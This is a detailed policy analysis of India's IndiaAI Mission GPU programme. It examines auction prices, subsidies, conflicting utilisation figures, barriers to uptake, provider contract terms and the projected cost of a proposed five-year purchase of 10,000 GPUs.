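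Two other descriptions are harder to reconcile with these accounts. *India AI Stack* says that start-ups building Indian models get up to 25% of their compute costs covered through a mix of grants and equity. For Sarvam that would be about ₹62 crore, which matches none of the reported amounts, and the government published its much larger figure for Sarvam only 17 days later. Free Press Journal gives the limit for selected model-builders as 40%, but it may have been repeating the general rule.

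Under the current rule, ordinary users get a subsidy of up to 40% of the L1 price. Foundation-model builders probably have their full compute bill covered, at least in Sarvam's case, but there seems to be no public order that sets a percentage for all of them. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* puts support for BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay, at ₹900–988.6 crore, and support for some of the other builders at as little as ₹2.61 crore.

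These few large deals account for much of the Mission's spending on compute. In mid-2025, when the full subsidies were reported, the Mission had disbursed about ₹111.85 crore under its GPU scheme. Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore was equivalent to 88% of that. By about May 2026, the total subsidy allocated had grown to ₹1,325.87 crore, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. This was 29% of the budget for the whole compute pillar.

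*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports the government's August 2026 count of 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects. Those projects must leave out most of the work on foundation models, so the count greatly understates the computing that the Mission has paid for. Sarvam's contract alone came to nearly twice as many hours. Even if all 93.18 lakh hours had been on B200s and the Mission had paid the full L1 price, they would have cost only about ₹271 crore, a fifth of the subsidy already allocated.

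### The official "market price"

The January 2025 tables list each L1 price with a "market price" and the discount from it. For one H100 SXM, the market price is ₹480 an hour and the discount is 65%. For eight, the market price is ₹11,208.48 an hour and the discount is 88%. E2E bid ₹170 per chip in both cases, so the discount is larger for eight only because the market price per chip rises from ₹480 to ₹1,401.

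The same ₹11,208.48 appears beside a bundle of eight H100 PCIe chips from Locuz, a reseller of Amazon's cloud. It is probably Amazon's list price, which the ministry then also used to judge E2E's much lower bid. Few customers can have paid it for long. Four months later Vensysco, another Amazon reseller, won the category for that bundle at ₹2,008, less than a fifth of the supposed market price.

Other entries seem to come from the bidders' own price lists. CtrlS's market price for a single H100 PCIe is exactly one and a half times its bid at all four rental lengths, so the bid always appears to be a third off. Such a discount shows how far below its own list price a company bid, but it is little guide to what a customer could have paid elsewhere.

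The government's later comparisons imply smaller savings. In February 2026 it put global rates at more than ₹200 an hour, and Inc42 reported an earlier official range of $2.30–3, or roughly ₹200–250. Against those figures, an L1 price of ₹153 saves an H100 user roughly a quarter to two-fifths before any subsidy, which is substantial but far below 88%. All these comparisons are too old to show what a foreign customer would pay now.

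### Can the low bids last?

When the B200's price fell to ₹290.70 in April 2026, executives at several companies that qualified for round four questioned whether such pricing was sustainable, TelecomLive reported. Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA B200 pricing cut in India's latest AI compute tender round* attributes the concern to hardware costs and the currency. Bidders had already warned about rising costs, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*.

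Providers earn rupees from the Mission but buy chips that are generally priced in dollars. Parameter converts ₹290.70 to about $3.10, which implies an exchange rate of nearly ₹94 to the dollar. At the March 2024 rate of ₹83, the same bid would have been worth $3.50. The rupee's fall has therefore cut the dollar value of every price in the tables by about 11%, on top of the reductions that companies bid themselves.

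Hardware has also become harder to get. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in October that Indian AI companies were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Founders described waits of three to four months for GPUs. Gokul N A, who founded the robotics company CynLr, said that prices for industrial-grade chipsets sometimes changed by a factor of two or three. Expensive memory is a particular problem for the Mission's providers because each high-end GPU contains a lot of it.

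Sahdev, by contrast, argues that the long-run price of computing is already collapsing without public help, as chips improve and older equipment becomes cheap to rent. If he is right, a price that can only fall is sensible, because it stops the Mission from overpaying for ageing H100s. But a long-run decline doesn't protect a company that has to buy B200s during a shortage, and may even hurt it, since the company pays a high price now and competes with cheaper chips later.

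Bidders have some protection because they can refuse to match an L1 price, as the Amazon resellers did in the first round. If the price of a new chip falls too far, companies will probably offer the Mission fewer of those chips or keep them for customers who pay commercial rates.

Providers can also accept a low price more easily if their chips are always in use. Cloud providers plan for full use so that they can recover their investment within three years, according to Outlook Business' article on the 100% subsidy. A B200 that earned ₹290.70 every hour for three years would bring in about ₹76 lakh, which would have to cover the chip, electricity, staff and interest. If the provider found customers for only half of those hours, it would earn about ₹38 lakh, but most of its costs would stay the same.

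## How much of the capacity is used, and why not more?

In early 2026, approved users were running about a fifth of the GPUs that companies had committed to the Mission. The government does not seem to have released a newer count. Most of the use probably came from a few teams training large AI models, since the Mission's other projects needed only about a thousand chips in total. Slow approvals may well put users off, but it seems at least as important that demand is weak among ordinary customers, some of whom get free computing elsewhere.

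### The published counts

In the first count, from mid-2025, IndiaAI had allocated 4,423 GPUs, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report that used the Mission's own data. Sarvam AI had 4,096 of them, and all other customers shared the remaining 327.

Around the end of 2025, IndiaAI's compute portal listed 21,986 of 38,183 GPUs as assigned to AI workloads. The Mission's chief executive expected the share to rise, but the next counts were lower. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution, a public-policy think tank, called the portal "heavily underutilised", with 15,114 GPUs in use and just over 300 users.

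In early March the Economic Times reported that only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal were in use. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) preserves the opening lines of that report. The blog veda.ng gives the figures, which the newspaper took from a letter IndiaAI had sent to its providers. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to approved users, who were using 7,418. The letter doesn't seem to be public, so the numbers depend on the newspaper's reading of it, but no other source separates assigned GPUs from those in use.

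| Date | GPUs | What the figure counts | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 4,423 | Allocated to approved users | 13% of 34,333 |
| About the end of 2025 | 21,986 | Assigned, according to the compute portal | 58% of 38,183 |
| February 2026 | 15,114 | "In use", according to Takshashila Institution | 38% of about 40,000 |
| Early 2026 | 12,638 | Assigned, according to IndiaAI's letter | 38% of 33,099 |
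| Early 2026 | 7,418 | Utilised, according to the same letter | 22% of 33,099 |

IndiaAI had promised to publish utilisation reports "next quarter" but had not done so by 9 July 2026, according to *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (Tarry Singh, 2026), an essay by the founder of an AI company. The official who complained to Business Standard in October about uptake gave no number.

### Why the counts disagree

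The two counts of assigned GPUs, 21,986 and 12,638, are only a few months apart. The number assigned is unlikely to have fallen by more than 9,000 in that time, so the portal's count probably covered something broader.

It may have been adding up every allotment since the portal opened in March 2025. IndiaAI's public list of users has columns for each project's allocation date and duration, with a grand total at the top. A cumulative total would still include projects that had finished. Sarvam's six-month allotment was recorded by mid-2025, so it could have ended by the time of the letter. That allotment alone would explain more than two-fifths of the gap.

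The portal may also have counted chips for projects that had not yet started. At about the same time, it listed ₹761 crore of subsidy as "disbursed", but the whole Mission had received only ₹400.94 crore from the government by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites. The ₹761 crore must therefore be mostly money promised to users, and the portal may have counted GPUs the same way.

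Takshashila Institution's figure of 15,114 GPUs "in use" appears to be another count of assigned chips. It is 38% of the roughly 40,000 GPUs the institution thought were on offer, the same share that the letter gives for assigned chips. If users had been running 15,114 GPUs in February, the letter's figure for utilised chips would be too low by half.

The letter's total of 33,099 committed GPUs is lower than the 38,231 that the government told Parliament in March it had onboarded, possibly because some providers have withdrawn chips or not yet confirmed them. The choice of total makes little difference, because 7,418 GPUs is 22% of the smaller total and 19% of the larger.

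Measuring use against installed chips would change the share more. Outlook Business put the installed total at just over 17,300 in June 2025. If the providers had installed no more after that, users would have been running 43% of the installed chips. The providers had almost certainly installed more by early 2026, so the true share was probably between 22% and 43%.

These figures cover only the Mission's users. The other 25,681 committed chips were not necessarily idle, since providers may have rented some of them to private customers. Rented GPUs can also sit unused. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that Sarvam's GPUs were often underused during its early training runs while slower processors prepared the data.

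### Checking the counts against GPU-hours

The government gave Parliament a different measure in mid-2026. According to *IndiaAI Mission* in July and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* in August, it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. A pool of 38,183 GPUs running all year would supply about 334 million:

38,183 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 334.5 million GPU-hours

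The sanctioned hours are 2.8% of that, but this does not show that the rest of the pool was idle. The sanctioned total cannot include Sarvam's six-month allotment, which alone came to about 18 million GPU-hours. The ministry probably left out the other foundation-model builders too. Its August answer, summarised in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, listed the 20 selected models separately from the 237 projects, and PIB places Sarvam's compute support under the Innovation Centre, not the compute pillar. Neither document states the exclusion outright.

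The subsidy figures give a very rough idea of how much is missing. At about ₹137 per GPU-hour, the cost of Sarvam's, the ₹1,325.87 crore the Mission had allocated by about May 2026 would cover about 97 million hours if it paid the full price for everyone, or about 242 million if it paid 40%. Both totals are more than ten times the number given to Parliament, although some of those hours may not have been used yet.

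The 93.18 lakh figure is still useful as a measure of ordinary demand. The average project received about 39,300 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for just under seven months. Together, the 237 projects received enough hours to keep about 1,060 GPUs busy for a year, about a seventh of the 7,418 that the letter listed as utilised. The two figures come from different months, but they suggest that foundation-model teams were doing most of the computing, as Sarvam was in 2025.

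Use of the Mission's GPUs will therefore be uneven. When Sarvam finishes a training run, it can free almost four times as many chips as all the ordinary projects need. The provider then suddenly has spare chips to sell, but it may need them back when the next team starts.

Government bodies are the largest group of ordinary users. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government entities, 46 to start-ups and small businesses, 30 to early-stage start-ups and 27 to academics and researchers, according to IANS (2026). The total grew by 47 over the next four months, about 12 a month.

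Counts of users vary as much as counts of chips. The Takshashila Institution gives just over 300, and veda.ng gets 305 by adding up the categories in a February parliamentary answer, some of which may overlap. IndiaAI's front page from around mid-2026 gives 197 "end users". On any of these counts, the Mission has at least 100 GPUs for every user.

### How a user gets access

Applicants first log in to IndiaAI's compute portal with a government digital identity. They upload proof of eligibility, which an official checks. They then submit a project proposal that covers the technical approach, the expected impact and a draft bill for the chips and services they want, along with any request for a subsidy.

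Requests above the 5,000-hour limit for automatic approval go to the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee. One eight-GPU server reaches that limit in 26 days.

Applicants can submit requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes the list of approved users on the 10th of the following month. Someone who applies on 25 June could have an answer on 10 July, but someone who is ready a day later has to wait until 10 August, about 45 days. The approval lapses if the user doesn't start within 30 days. Users pay their share of the bill directly to the provider.

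The eligibility rules exclude some applicants before they reach the committee. Start-ups need official recognition, which is open only to companies up to ten years old with annual turnover of no more than ₹100 crore. They also need experience in AI and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹1 crore in funding (about $53,000 or $106,000 at mid-2026 rates). Researchers can qualify with an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal. Students need an IndiaAI fellowship or a suitable project, and some categories of applicant need a letter from a senior official.

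These requirements would be modest for an established laboratory, but a new researcher or a founder who has not yet raised money could easily fail to meet them. The Mission had still approved 30 projects from early-stage start-ups by March.

### Why most GPUs never reach a user

Of the 25,681 committed GPUs that the Mission's users were not running, 20,461 (about 80%) had never been assigned to anyone, according to the letter to providers. The other 5,220 had an approved user who wasn't using them. Problems that begin only once a user has a GPU can therefore directly explain about a fifth of the shortfall at most, though they could also contribute indirectly if a poor reputation discouraged people from applying.

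Some of the unassigned chips may not have been running. According to TelecomLive, The Economic Times listed the "long deployment timeframe" first among its three causes. The 2025 installation count supports this explanation, though the delay probably matters less now because the providers have had another year and a half to install the chips.

The newspaper also blamed slow allocation. The portal's calendar shows that anyone who wants a server for a full month normally waits several weeks, while a start-up could rent the same chips from a commercial cloud much sooner. The Takshashila Institution argues that the subsidy causes the delay, because cheap compute is limited and the government has to vet applicants to prevent waste, so users wait longer in exchange for the lower price.

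That reasoning works better when chips are scarce. With more than 20,000 GPUs unassigned, the government has little need to ration them, though it must still watch the subsidy budget. It could admit more users at the full L1 price, which would cost the Mission nothing and still be cheap by the government's own comparisons.

Nobody has shown how many users the rules keep out. Takshashila Institution says only that low use "may simply be a result of bureaucratic hurdles". The best test would be to compare the GPU-hours that applicants request each month with the GPU-hours that the committee refuses or delays. If applicants requested 20,000 GPUs' worth and the committee approved 12,000, the procedure would be to blame, but faster approvals would not help much if hardly anyone was applying. IndiaAI does not seem to publish either number.

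People who work with the Mission disagree about whom it should favour. In Akshita Singh's interviews for Business Standard, *India's AI compute race* (2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, warned that allocating chips first come, first served would help institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He wanted researchers in areas such as Indian-language AI to get a basic allowance with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wanted to concentrate the chips on a few strong teams. Judging by its figures, the Mission's current allocation seems much closer to Balaji's model. Because so many chips are unassigned, a larger allowance for researchers would take few away from those teams.

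### Are they the wrong chips?

Subbarao also told Akshita Singh that a major portion of the available GPUs suited inference better than training advanced models. But about 72% of the GPUs in IndiaAI's table of providers are H100s, H200s and B200s, which are good training chips. He may have meant that the GPUs are spread across too many companies. A large training run needs thousands of chips linked by a fast network, and a few hundred H100s at each of several companies cannot easily do the same job.

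The pool may instead have too few cheaper chips for customers who mainly run inference. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the cloud consultancy digiCloud Solutions, said that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for GPUs wanted them for inference, although training still used about 80% of the hours. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, said his firm mainly used GPUs for inference and fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further on specialised data). Many such customers need only a few chips at a time, and the cheaper L4 and L40S make up only about 7% of the pool.

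Small users can still rent a single powerful chip. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner* (2026), a guide that matches chips to tasks, recommends one H200 for summarising documents or fine-tuning a speech-recognition model.

The auctions produced uneven bundle prices that make medium-sized jobs expensive for their size. In March 2026, four H200s cost ₹1,020 an hour, only 9% less than eight. A team that needs four therefore has a good reason to rent chips it doesn't need or look elsewhere, but there is no evidence on how many users this pricing has driven away.

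### Problems after a GPU is assigned

The third cause in TelecomLive's extract is the "financial constraints" of the companies using the chips. This could explain many of the 5,220 GPUs that were assigned but not in use. An ordinary user still has to pay about 60% of the price, and may be approved without having the money. The extract gives no figures for unpaid bills or late payments, so it is unclear whether users were defaulting or delaying the start of their projects.

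The complaint about short leases is more specific but has less evidence to support it. Kate told Akshita Singh that a seven-day limit on leases created "real operational risk" for fine-tuning. If a job isn't finished when the lease ends, the user may have to save the half-trained model and hope to get another machine. A few weeks later, Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) mentioned the same limit for "some fine-tuning workloads", as well as uncertain renewals.

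The limit on lease length cannot apply to everyone, because companies bid separate prices for rentals of one, six and twelve months, and Sarvam got its chips for six months. Kate's account of the terms may be slightly imprecise, since he said the Mission usually covered 40–60% of the cost, while the official limit for ordinary users is 40%. Some users probably face very short leases, but there is no evidence that these leases explain a large share of the unused chips.

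There is some evidence of unreliable service, though it may not concern the Mission's providers. Subbarao considered reliable operation the part that the Mission had "not yet solved completely", but his example was AIRAWAT, an older government supercomputer for AI. According to NVIDIA, Sarvam's early GPU clusters were unreliable during month-long training runs. NVIDIA doesn't name the clusters' operator, and it has an interest in emphasising problems that its engineers helped to fix. Month-long runs are especially vulnerable because one failed chip can interrupt thousands of others. Someone running a small chatbot would notice such failures much less.

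### Free credits and cloud tools

Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with the Mission by giving many start-ups free credits for their cloud services, often through the venture-capital funds that back the companies. *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn’t*, an article in The Ken from about April 2026, gives these bundled credits as the reason start-ups choose the American clouds. Rahul Agarwalla, managing partner of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures, told Business Standard in October that because of such credits, the cost of compute was not a problem for start-ups in their first year.

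A start-up with cloud credits can run eight H100s for a month without spending any cash, while the Mission would charge it more than ₹4.6 lakh even with its 40% subsidy. By the time the credits run out, the company has built its product with one cloud's tools, and moving would take extra work.

Those tools are an advantage in themselves. Agrawal pointed out that the global clouds combine credits with managed services and technical support. With a managed service, the cloud company keeps the software running, adds machines when traffic rises and replaces failed ones, so the customer doesn't need engineers for this. Someone who gets a bare server from the Mission may have to set all of this up themselves.

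IndiaAI does list software for managing AI models and ready-made tools for translation and speech among the portal's services. Six of the 14 companies resell capacity from Amazon or Google, so some of the Mission's users might get a familiar system, although it is unclear how many of the usual tools come with it.

Surveys give only indirect support. Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* (2026) covers a report in which 85% of Indian AI developers used a public cloud and 74.5% thought they had enough choice of provider. The public cloud provider could be an Indian company such as E2E as well as Amazon. Still, developers satisfied with their options have little reason to write a project proposal and wait for a committee's decision.

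The Takshashila Institution proposes replacing the portal's fixed quotas with vouchers that users could spend on any cloud meeting common technical standards. In return, users would release their models and data openly. This would address both the waiting and the lack of tools. But it might worsen the providers' problem, since many users would presumably spend their vouchers at Amazon or Google, and the chips at Yotta or E2E would stay unused.

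### Is there enough demand in India?

The 237 ordinary projects needed little computing, even at subsidised prices and more than a year after the portal opened, which supports the official's October complaint about uptake.

The commercial market also offers some evidence of weak demand. E2E's GPU utilisation had fallen sharply in recent quarters, according to The Ken. E2E can sell to customers who don't go through the Mission's committee, so its utilisation is better evidence of weak demand than the Mission's own figures, which combine demand with the effects of the rules. But E2E was also adding GPUs, which would have lowered its utilisation for a while even if its customers' use had stayed the same. Rhodium Group's finding that subsidised Indian capacity was badly underused also suggests weak demand.

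Other companies describe a shortage. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said in October 2026, "Right now, I don't have enough GPUs." His suppliers had told him to expect a wait of three to six months, Business Standard reported. Agarwalla said demand exceeded supply and customers could get capacity more easily if they committed to three years, which is difficult for a start-up that cannot predict its needs.

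Companies are waiting for GPUs while the government is looking for people to use them, partly because some of these companies need something different from what the Mission offers. CynLr, the robotics company whose founder complained about delays, was ordering GPU cards and industrial-grade chipsets, and it can't replace a part it needs on site with an H100 in a Mumbai data centre. Juspay could perhaps use rented chips, but with a profit of ₹62 crore in 2024–25, it probably has too much turnover to count as a start-up under the Mission's rules. It may also want permanent capacity, which fits awkwardly with a scheme that approves projects one at a time.

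These cases weaken the claim that India has no use for the chips. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that demand is too low among the users the Mission admits, on the terms it offers. If so, the government could put some of the idle GPUs to use by admitting larger Indian companies at commercial rates, without selling to foreign customers. But three or four companies with long waits are too few to show how many GPUs this would put to use, and the October report mentions no such plan.

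The government's expansion plans are weaker evidence of demand. Outlook Respawn reported in July that India was aiming for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, more than twice the number onboarded. In February the ministry wanted 25,000 more, mainly B200s. Takshashila Institution took this as a response to growing demand, even though most of the existing chips were not in use. By October officials planned to add another 10,000.

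Some of these purchases may make sense despite the idle chips. A team training a very large model would much rather have thousands of new B200s in one place than the same number of older GPUs spread over several companies. Private investors are also betting on future demand. Neysa, the start-up in Netmagic's consortium, raised $1.2 billion in February 2026, half of it debt, and hopes to install about 20,000 Nvidia GPUs. The Ken called this a risky bet because the market had not yet seen adequate demand, and Neysa will have to repay its lenders even if demand stays low.

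## What do the contracts require, and what would a five-year purchase change?

A place on the Mission's list of providers lasts 36 months but guarantees no orders. The Mission pays only for the GPU time that approved users consume, so the companies have mostly carried the cost of idle chips. The five-year purchase that an official described in October 2026 would move that cost to the government, and at published prices the bill could exceed the Mission's whole compute budget. The existing terms probably never stopped providers from selling elsewhere, since at least one had an American customer by April 2026.

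### What a provider signs up to

The government published its tender, a Request for Empanelment, in August 2024 and later issued four sets of corrections. IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024) gives the contract length as 36 months. After bidding closed, IndiaAI added that the contracts could be extended by 12 months on terms both sides accepted. The first-round companies received their letters of intent in February 2025, so their contracts should end in early 2028, or early 2029 if extended.

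Each company had to offer at least 1,000 "AI compute units" within six months of signing an agreement, according to Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission* (2024), which quotes the tender. A unit had to reach only 15 teraflops, or 15 trillion calculations a second. The 1,000-unit minimum explains why three providers offer exactly 1,000 chips and several others offer only slightly more. The ministry later adjusted the definition of a unit and lowered the turnover required of bidders because companies had complained that the terms shut out smaller firms, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*.

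Weeks before the first companies' deadline in August 2025, many GPUs had still not been installed. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that Yotta had installed nearly half of its allocation and NxtGen 51%. Cyfuture, which had just joined, had installed 4%. News coverage mentions no penalty for missing the deadline, and there seems to be no public case of the government imposing one.

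Under the contract, a provider gets little in return for meeting the deadline. According to the tender, the invitation was not an offer of a procurement agreement, so a company could install 1,000 chips and receive no orders. The contract also does not fix a price for three years, because IndiaAI can lower it under the quarterly bidding rule.

### Could providers already sell to other customers?

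Official notices and press reports about the tender don't mention any duty to reserve chips for the Mission or any ban on serving other customers. The only related condition they mention is data localisation, which means keeping data in India. Entrepreneur India's *1,000 GPUs To Be Procured Under IndiaAI Mission* says the tender took this into account. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that the contracts contain no exclusivity clauses, because short reports usually leave such clauses out. The companies' behaviour is a better guide to what the contracts allow.

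On 29 April 2026, E2E Networks (2026) told the stock exchange that it had signed a six-month, $7.7 million (about ₹73 crore) agreement with an American AI company that specialises in training large models. According to Multibagg AI's summary of an investor call about the first three months of 2026, E2E's managers said they did not force the Mission to take capacity and would sell whatever it left unused to other customers. By July the company had a subsidiary in Delaware. E2E's managing director, Tarun Dua, said in E2E Networks' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the subsidiary's job was to sell internationally and look after customers outside India.

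E2E is a listed company and would be very unlikely to tell its shareholders that it had breached a government contract. It had about 5,000 GPUs in July but only 3,401 in the official table, so the American customer may have used chips that E2E never offered to the Mission. But the managers' remark about unused capacity referred specifically to the Mission.

A general ban is also unlikely because of how the pool was assembled. Agrawal reported that providers and Amazon's resellers already had more than 10,000 of the first 14,000 GPUs before they joined. A ban would have forced them to turn away existing customers for a programme that did not guarantee new ones. It would make even less sense for the resellers, because Amazon and Google would have had to leave thousands of chips idle without payment.

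The providers probably could already sell spare GPU time abroad before October. They may have asked anyway because they wanted assurance about chips that the Mission could call on at short notice. A company that rents its 1,000 GPUs to a foreign customer for a year cannot give them to an Indian start-up during that time, so it would want to know beforehand whether IndiaAI would object. If so, the government's acceptance settled a question of priority between customers rather than lifting a ban.

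Providers also seem to have some freedom over which chips the Mission gets. E2E switched on 1,024 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in May 2026, and by July they were close to fully used. When an investor asked whether E2E had committed them to IndiaAI, Dua said it was still working with customers and would know more in a couple of weeks.

### Who pays for an idle chip?

Under the original terms, IndiaAI would pay for "the utilised AI services" of approved projects, up to the approved subsidy, so a provider without users would receive nothing.

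In Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission*, Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, praised the government for letting providers "take on the investment risks" and putting its own money into helping users pay. CIO Insider's *IT Ministry Issues Letters of Intent to Bidders* (2025) reported that companies would take a more cautious approach, adjusting their investment and stock to the number of users who wanted each type of chip. That is a sensible way to limit losses, but it means a company may not have some of the GPUs it has promised until users want them.

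Large orders for the teams building foundation models give a provider much better protection. In September 2025, E2E announced an order to supply the start-up Gnani AI with H100s and H200s for 360 days. Angel One gives the size as 12,994,560 GPU-hours and the value as about ₹177 crore. That number of hours is exactly what 1,504 GPUs supply if they run day and night for 360 days:

1,504 GPUs × 24 hours × 360 days = 12,994,560 GPU-hours

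The order therefore counts every hour of the period, including those when Gnani's engineers have nothing to run. If E2E bills on that basis, it earns about ₹136 an hour even when the GPUs are idle. A second order gave another start-up, GAN AI, 1,024 H200s for 12 months at ₹88.02 crore, according to India Infoline's *E2E Networks Wins ₹88 Crore GPU Infrastructure Contract from IndiaAI* (2025). That is just under ₹100 an hour.

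The two orders together cover 2,528 GPUs, about half of what E2E had in July 2026. GAN's one-year order began with its allocation in August 2025, and Gnani's 360 days should end around January 2027. When each order ends, E2E has to find new work for chips that are more than a year older, probably at lower prices.

In round four, bidders complained that rising costs and short contracts would make large investments hard to sustain. Cloud providers plan to recover their investment over three years, and a one-year order, the longest priced in the published L1 tables, covers only one of them. Several of the smaller providers may have no orders, which would leave all three years uncovered.

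### The five-year purchase

An official told Business Standard that the five-year purchase, which would cover 10,000 new GPUs, would give the winning bidders the right valuation for their chips and help them attract investors.

A five-year purchase would make it easier for a provider to raise money. Suppose a provider wants to borrow for 1,000 B200s. Under the old terms, it has a place on a list and a price that other bidders can undercut in three months, and the programme's users were running about a fifth of the committed chips in early 2026. Under the new terms, it would have a buyer that had promised to pay for every hour until the early 2030s. At the April 2026 price of ₹290.70 an hour, that promise would be worth ₹1,273 crore (about $135 million at ₹94 to the dollar). A lender could set a repayment schedule against that income, and an investor could value the company without guessing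 how many Indian start-ups will apply next year.

Lenders already give some weight to the government's involvement. When ICRA, a credit-rating agency, rated E2E's debt, it counted the Mission's strategic importance to the government and the money in the national budget in the company's favour. Firm multi-year contracts reassure lenders more. E2E has one worth ₹1,000 crore for Blackwell GPUs, according to Sahi's *E2E Networks Enters ₹1,000 Crore Agreement For NVIDIA Blackwell Cloud GPUs*. That is almost four times the combined value of the Gnani and GAN orders.

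How much a bank would lend against the Mission's promise depends on details the official did not give. The government might pay for all the hours or guarantee only a minimum. It might fix the price for five years or keep lowering it as new bids arrive. It might pay monthly, in advance, or, as now, only once a user has started, in which case the purchase would be little more than a forecast of demand.

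A five-year purchase would also outlast the original 36-month empanelment, even with the extra 12 months, so the new round needs different contracts. The Mission has five years of approved funding from March 2024. If the purchase began in early 2027, about three years of it would fall after that period, and the government would have to extend the Mission or find the money elsewhere. The October article does not mention an extension.

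### What could it cost?

Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours:

10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 5 years = 438 million GPU-hours

That is 47 times the August 2026 count for ordinary projects, which was 93.18 lakh hours (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). The table illustrates what the time would cost at four fixed prices if the government bought every hour, before users paid their share. The dollar figures use ₹94 to the dollar.

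| Price per GPU-hour | Basis | ₹ crore | US$ million | Share of compute budget | Share of whole Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹57 | Gaudi 2, the official's example | 2,497 | 266 | 55% | 24% |
| ₹115 | Average L1 price | 5,037 | 536 | 110% | 49% |
| ₹168 | MI300X, the official's example | 7,358 | 783 | 161% | 71% |
| ₹290.70 | B200, April 2026 | 12,733 | 1,355 | 279% | 123% |

The compute budget used here is the ₹4,563 crore that the Cabinet approved. Entrepreneur rounds it up to ₹5,000 crore, which makes the purchase at ₹115 seem to match the budget almost exactly. But the bottom row is probably closer to what the government wants to buy, because the ministry was mainly looking for B200s earlier in 2026.

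A five-year contract should cost less than these prices suggest. In January 2025, bidders charged 24% less per hour for an H100 SXM on a one-year rental than on demand. The same discount would reduce the B200 bill to about ₹9,700 crore, still more than twice the compute budget. A buyer that commits for five years could reasonably ask for a larger discount. But by about May 2026 the Mission had allocated ₹1,326 crore of its compute budget as subsidy, and the remaining ₹3,237 crore would cover 438 million hours only if each hour cost no more than ₹74, about a quarter of the B200's price.

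Users would also repay part of the cost. If they paid 60% of the price for every hour, the net cost at ₹290.70 would fall to ₹5,093 crore. Foundation-model teams would bring in much less, because the Mission apparently pays their whole bill. The Mission may take shares in return, as with Sarvam, but the 1–2% stake that Free Press Journal reported would be worth only ₹140–280 crore at the company's June 2026 valuation. The government also can't use shares to pay a provider's monthly invoice.

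Given these sums, the government probably does not intend to buy 10,000 B200s for five years from the Mission's present budget. It could be planning to buy cheaper chips, guarantee purchases for only part of the time, or draw on a new budget.

### The money released so far

By 9 February 2026, almost two years after the Cabinet's decision, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore. That is under 4% of the Mission's five-year outlay and a fifth of the ₹2,000 crore that ICRA said the government had budgeted for the Mission for the year to March 2026.

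The government owes little when it pays by use and few people use the chips, so slow spending does not prove that it is reluctant to pay. A five-year purchase would create a regular bill from the first month. Even at ₹115 an hour, the bill would be about ₹1,007 crore a year, two and a half times everything IndiaAI had received by that February. At the B200's price, it would be ₹2,547 crore a year.

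The large orders help explain how the compute portal could list ₹761 crore of subsidy as "disbursed" around the end of 2025. If the Mission pays the full bills for Sarvam, Gnani and GAN, it has promised those three companies ₹512 crore, two-thirds of the portal's figure. It cannot have paid all of that by December. E2E Networks (2025) said on 4 December that work on the Gnani order had started but the whole allocation would not be live until mid-January, so most of that bill was not yet due.

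IndiaAI's earlier figures fit the same pattern. Its mid-2025 total of about ₹111 crore in subsidies seems to include Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore. But Indian Infrastructure reported that Yotta received the chips for Sarvam only in early May, so Sarvam cannot have used six months of computing by mid-2025. "Disbursed" on the portal therefore most likely means that IndiaAI has approved the subsidy and will pay it over months as the provider delivers the service. The difference matters to lenders because providers need the cash to make their loan payments.

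### Low demand becomes the government's problem

The old and new terms cost the government the same only if every GPU is always in use. The next table compares them for 10,000 B200s over five years, again at ₹290.70 an hour and with users paying 60% of the price for the hours they use.

| Share of hours used | Cost if the Mission pays only for use (₹ crore) | Cost of a five-year purchase (₹ crore) |
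|---|---|---|
| 22%, as in early 2026 | 1,121 | 11,052 |
| 50% | 2,547 | 8,913 |
| 100% | 5,093 | 5,093 |

At the level of use in early 2026, the purchase would cost the government almost ten times as much as the old terms. Weak demand saves the government money under the old terms and hurts the providers. With a purchase, the government would pay the providers regardless of demand and lose ₹174 an hour in contributions for each missing user.

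If the government had already paid for five years of computing time, it would have a strong reason to approve applications faster and admit more kinds of user, since even a customer paying only ₹50 an hour would reduce its loss. But providers, which now have to attract and keep users, would have five years of guaranteed income and could let their service slip unless the contract tied payment to reliability.

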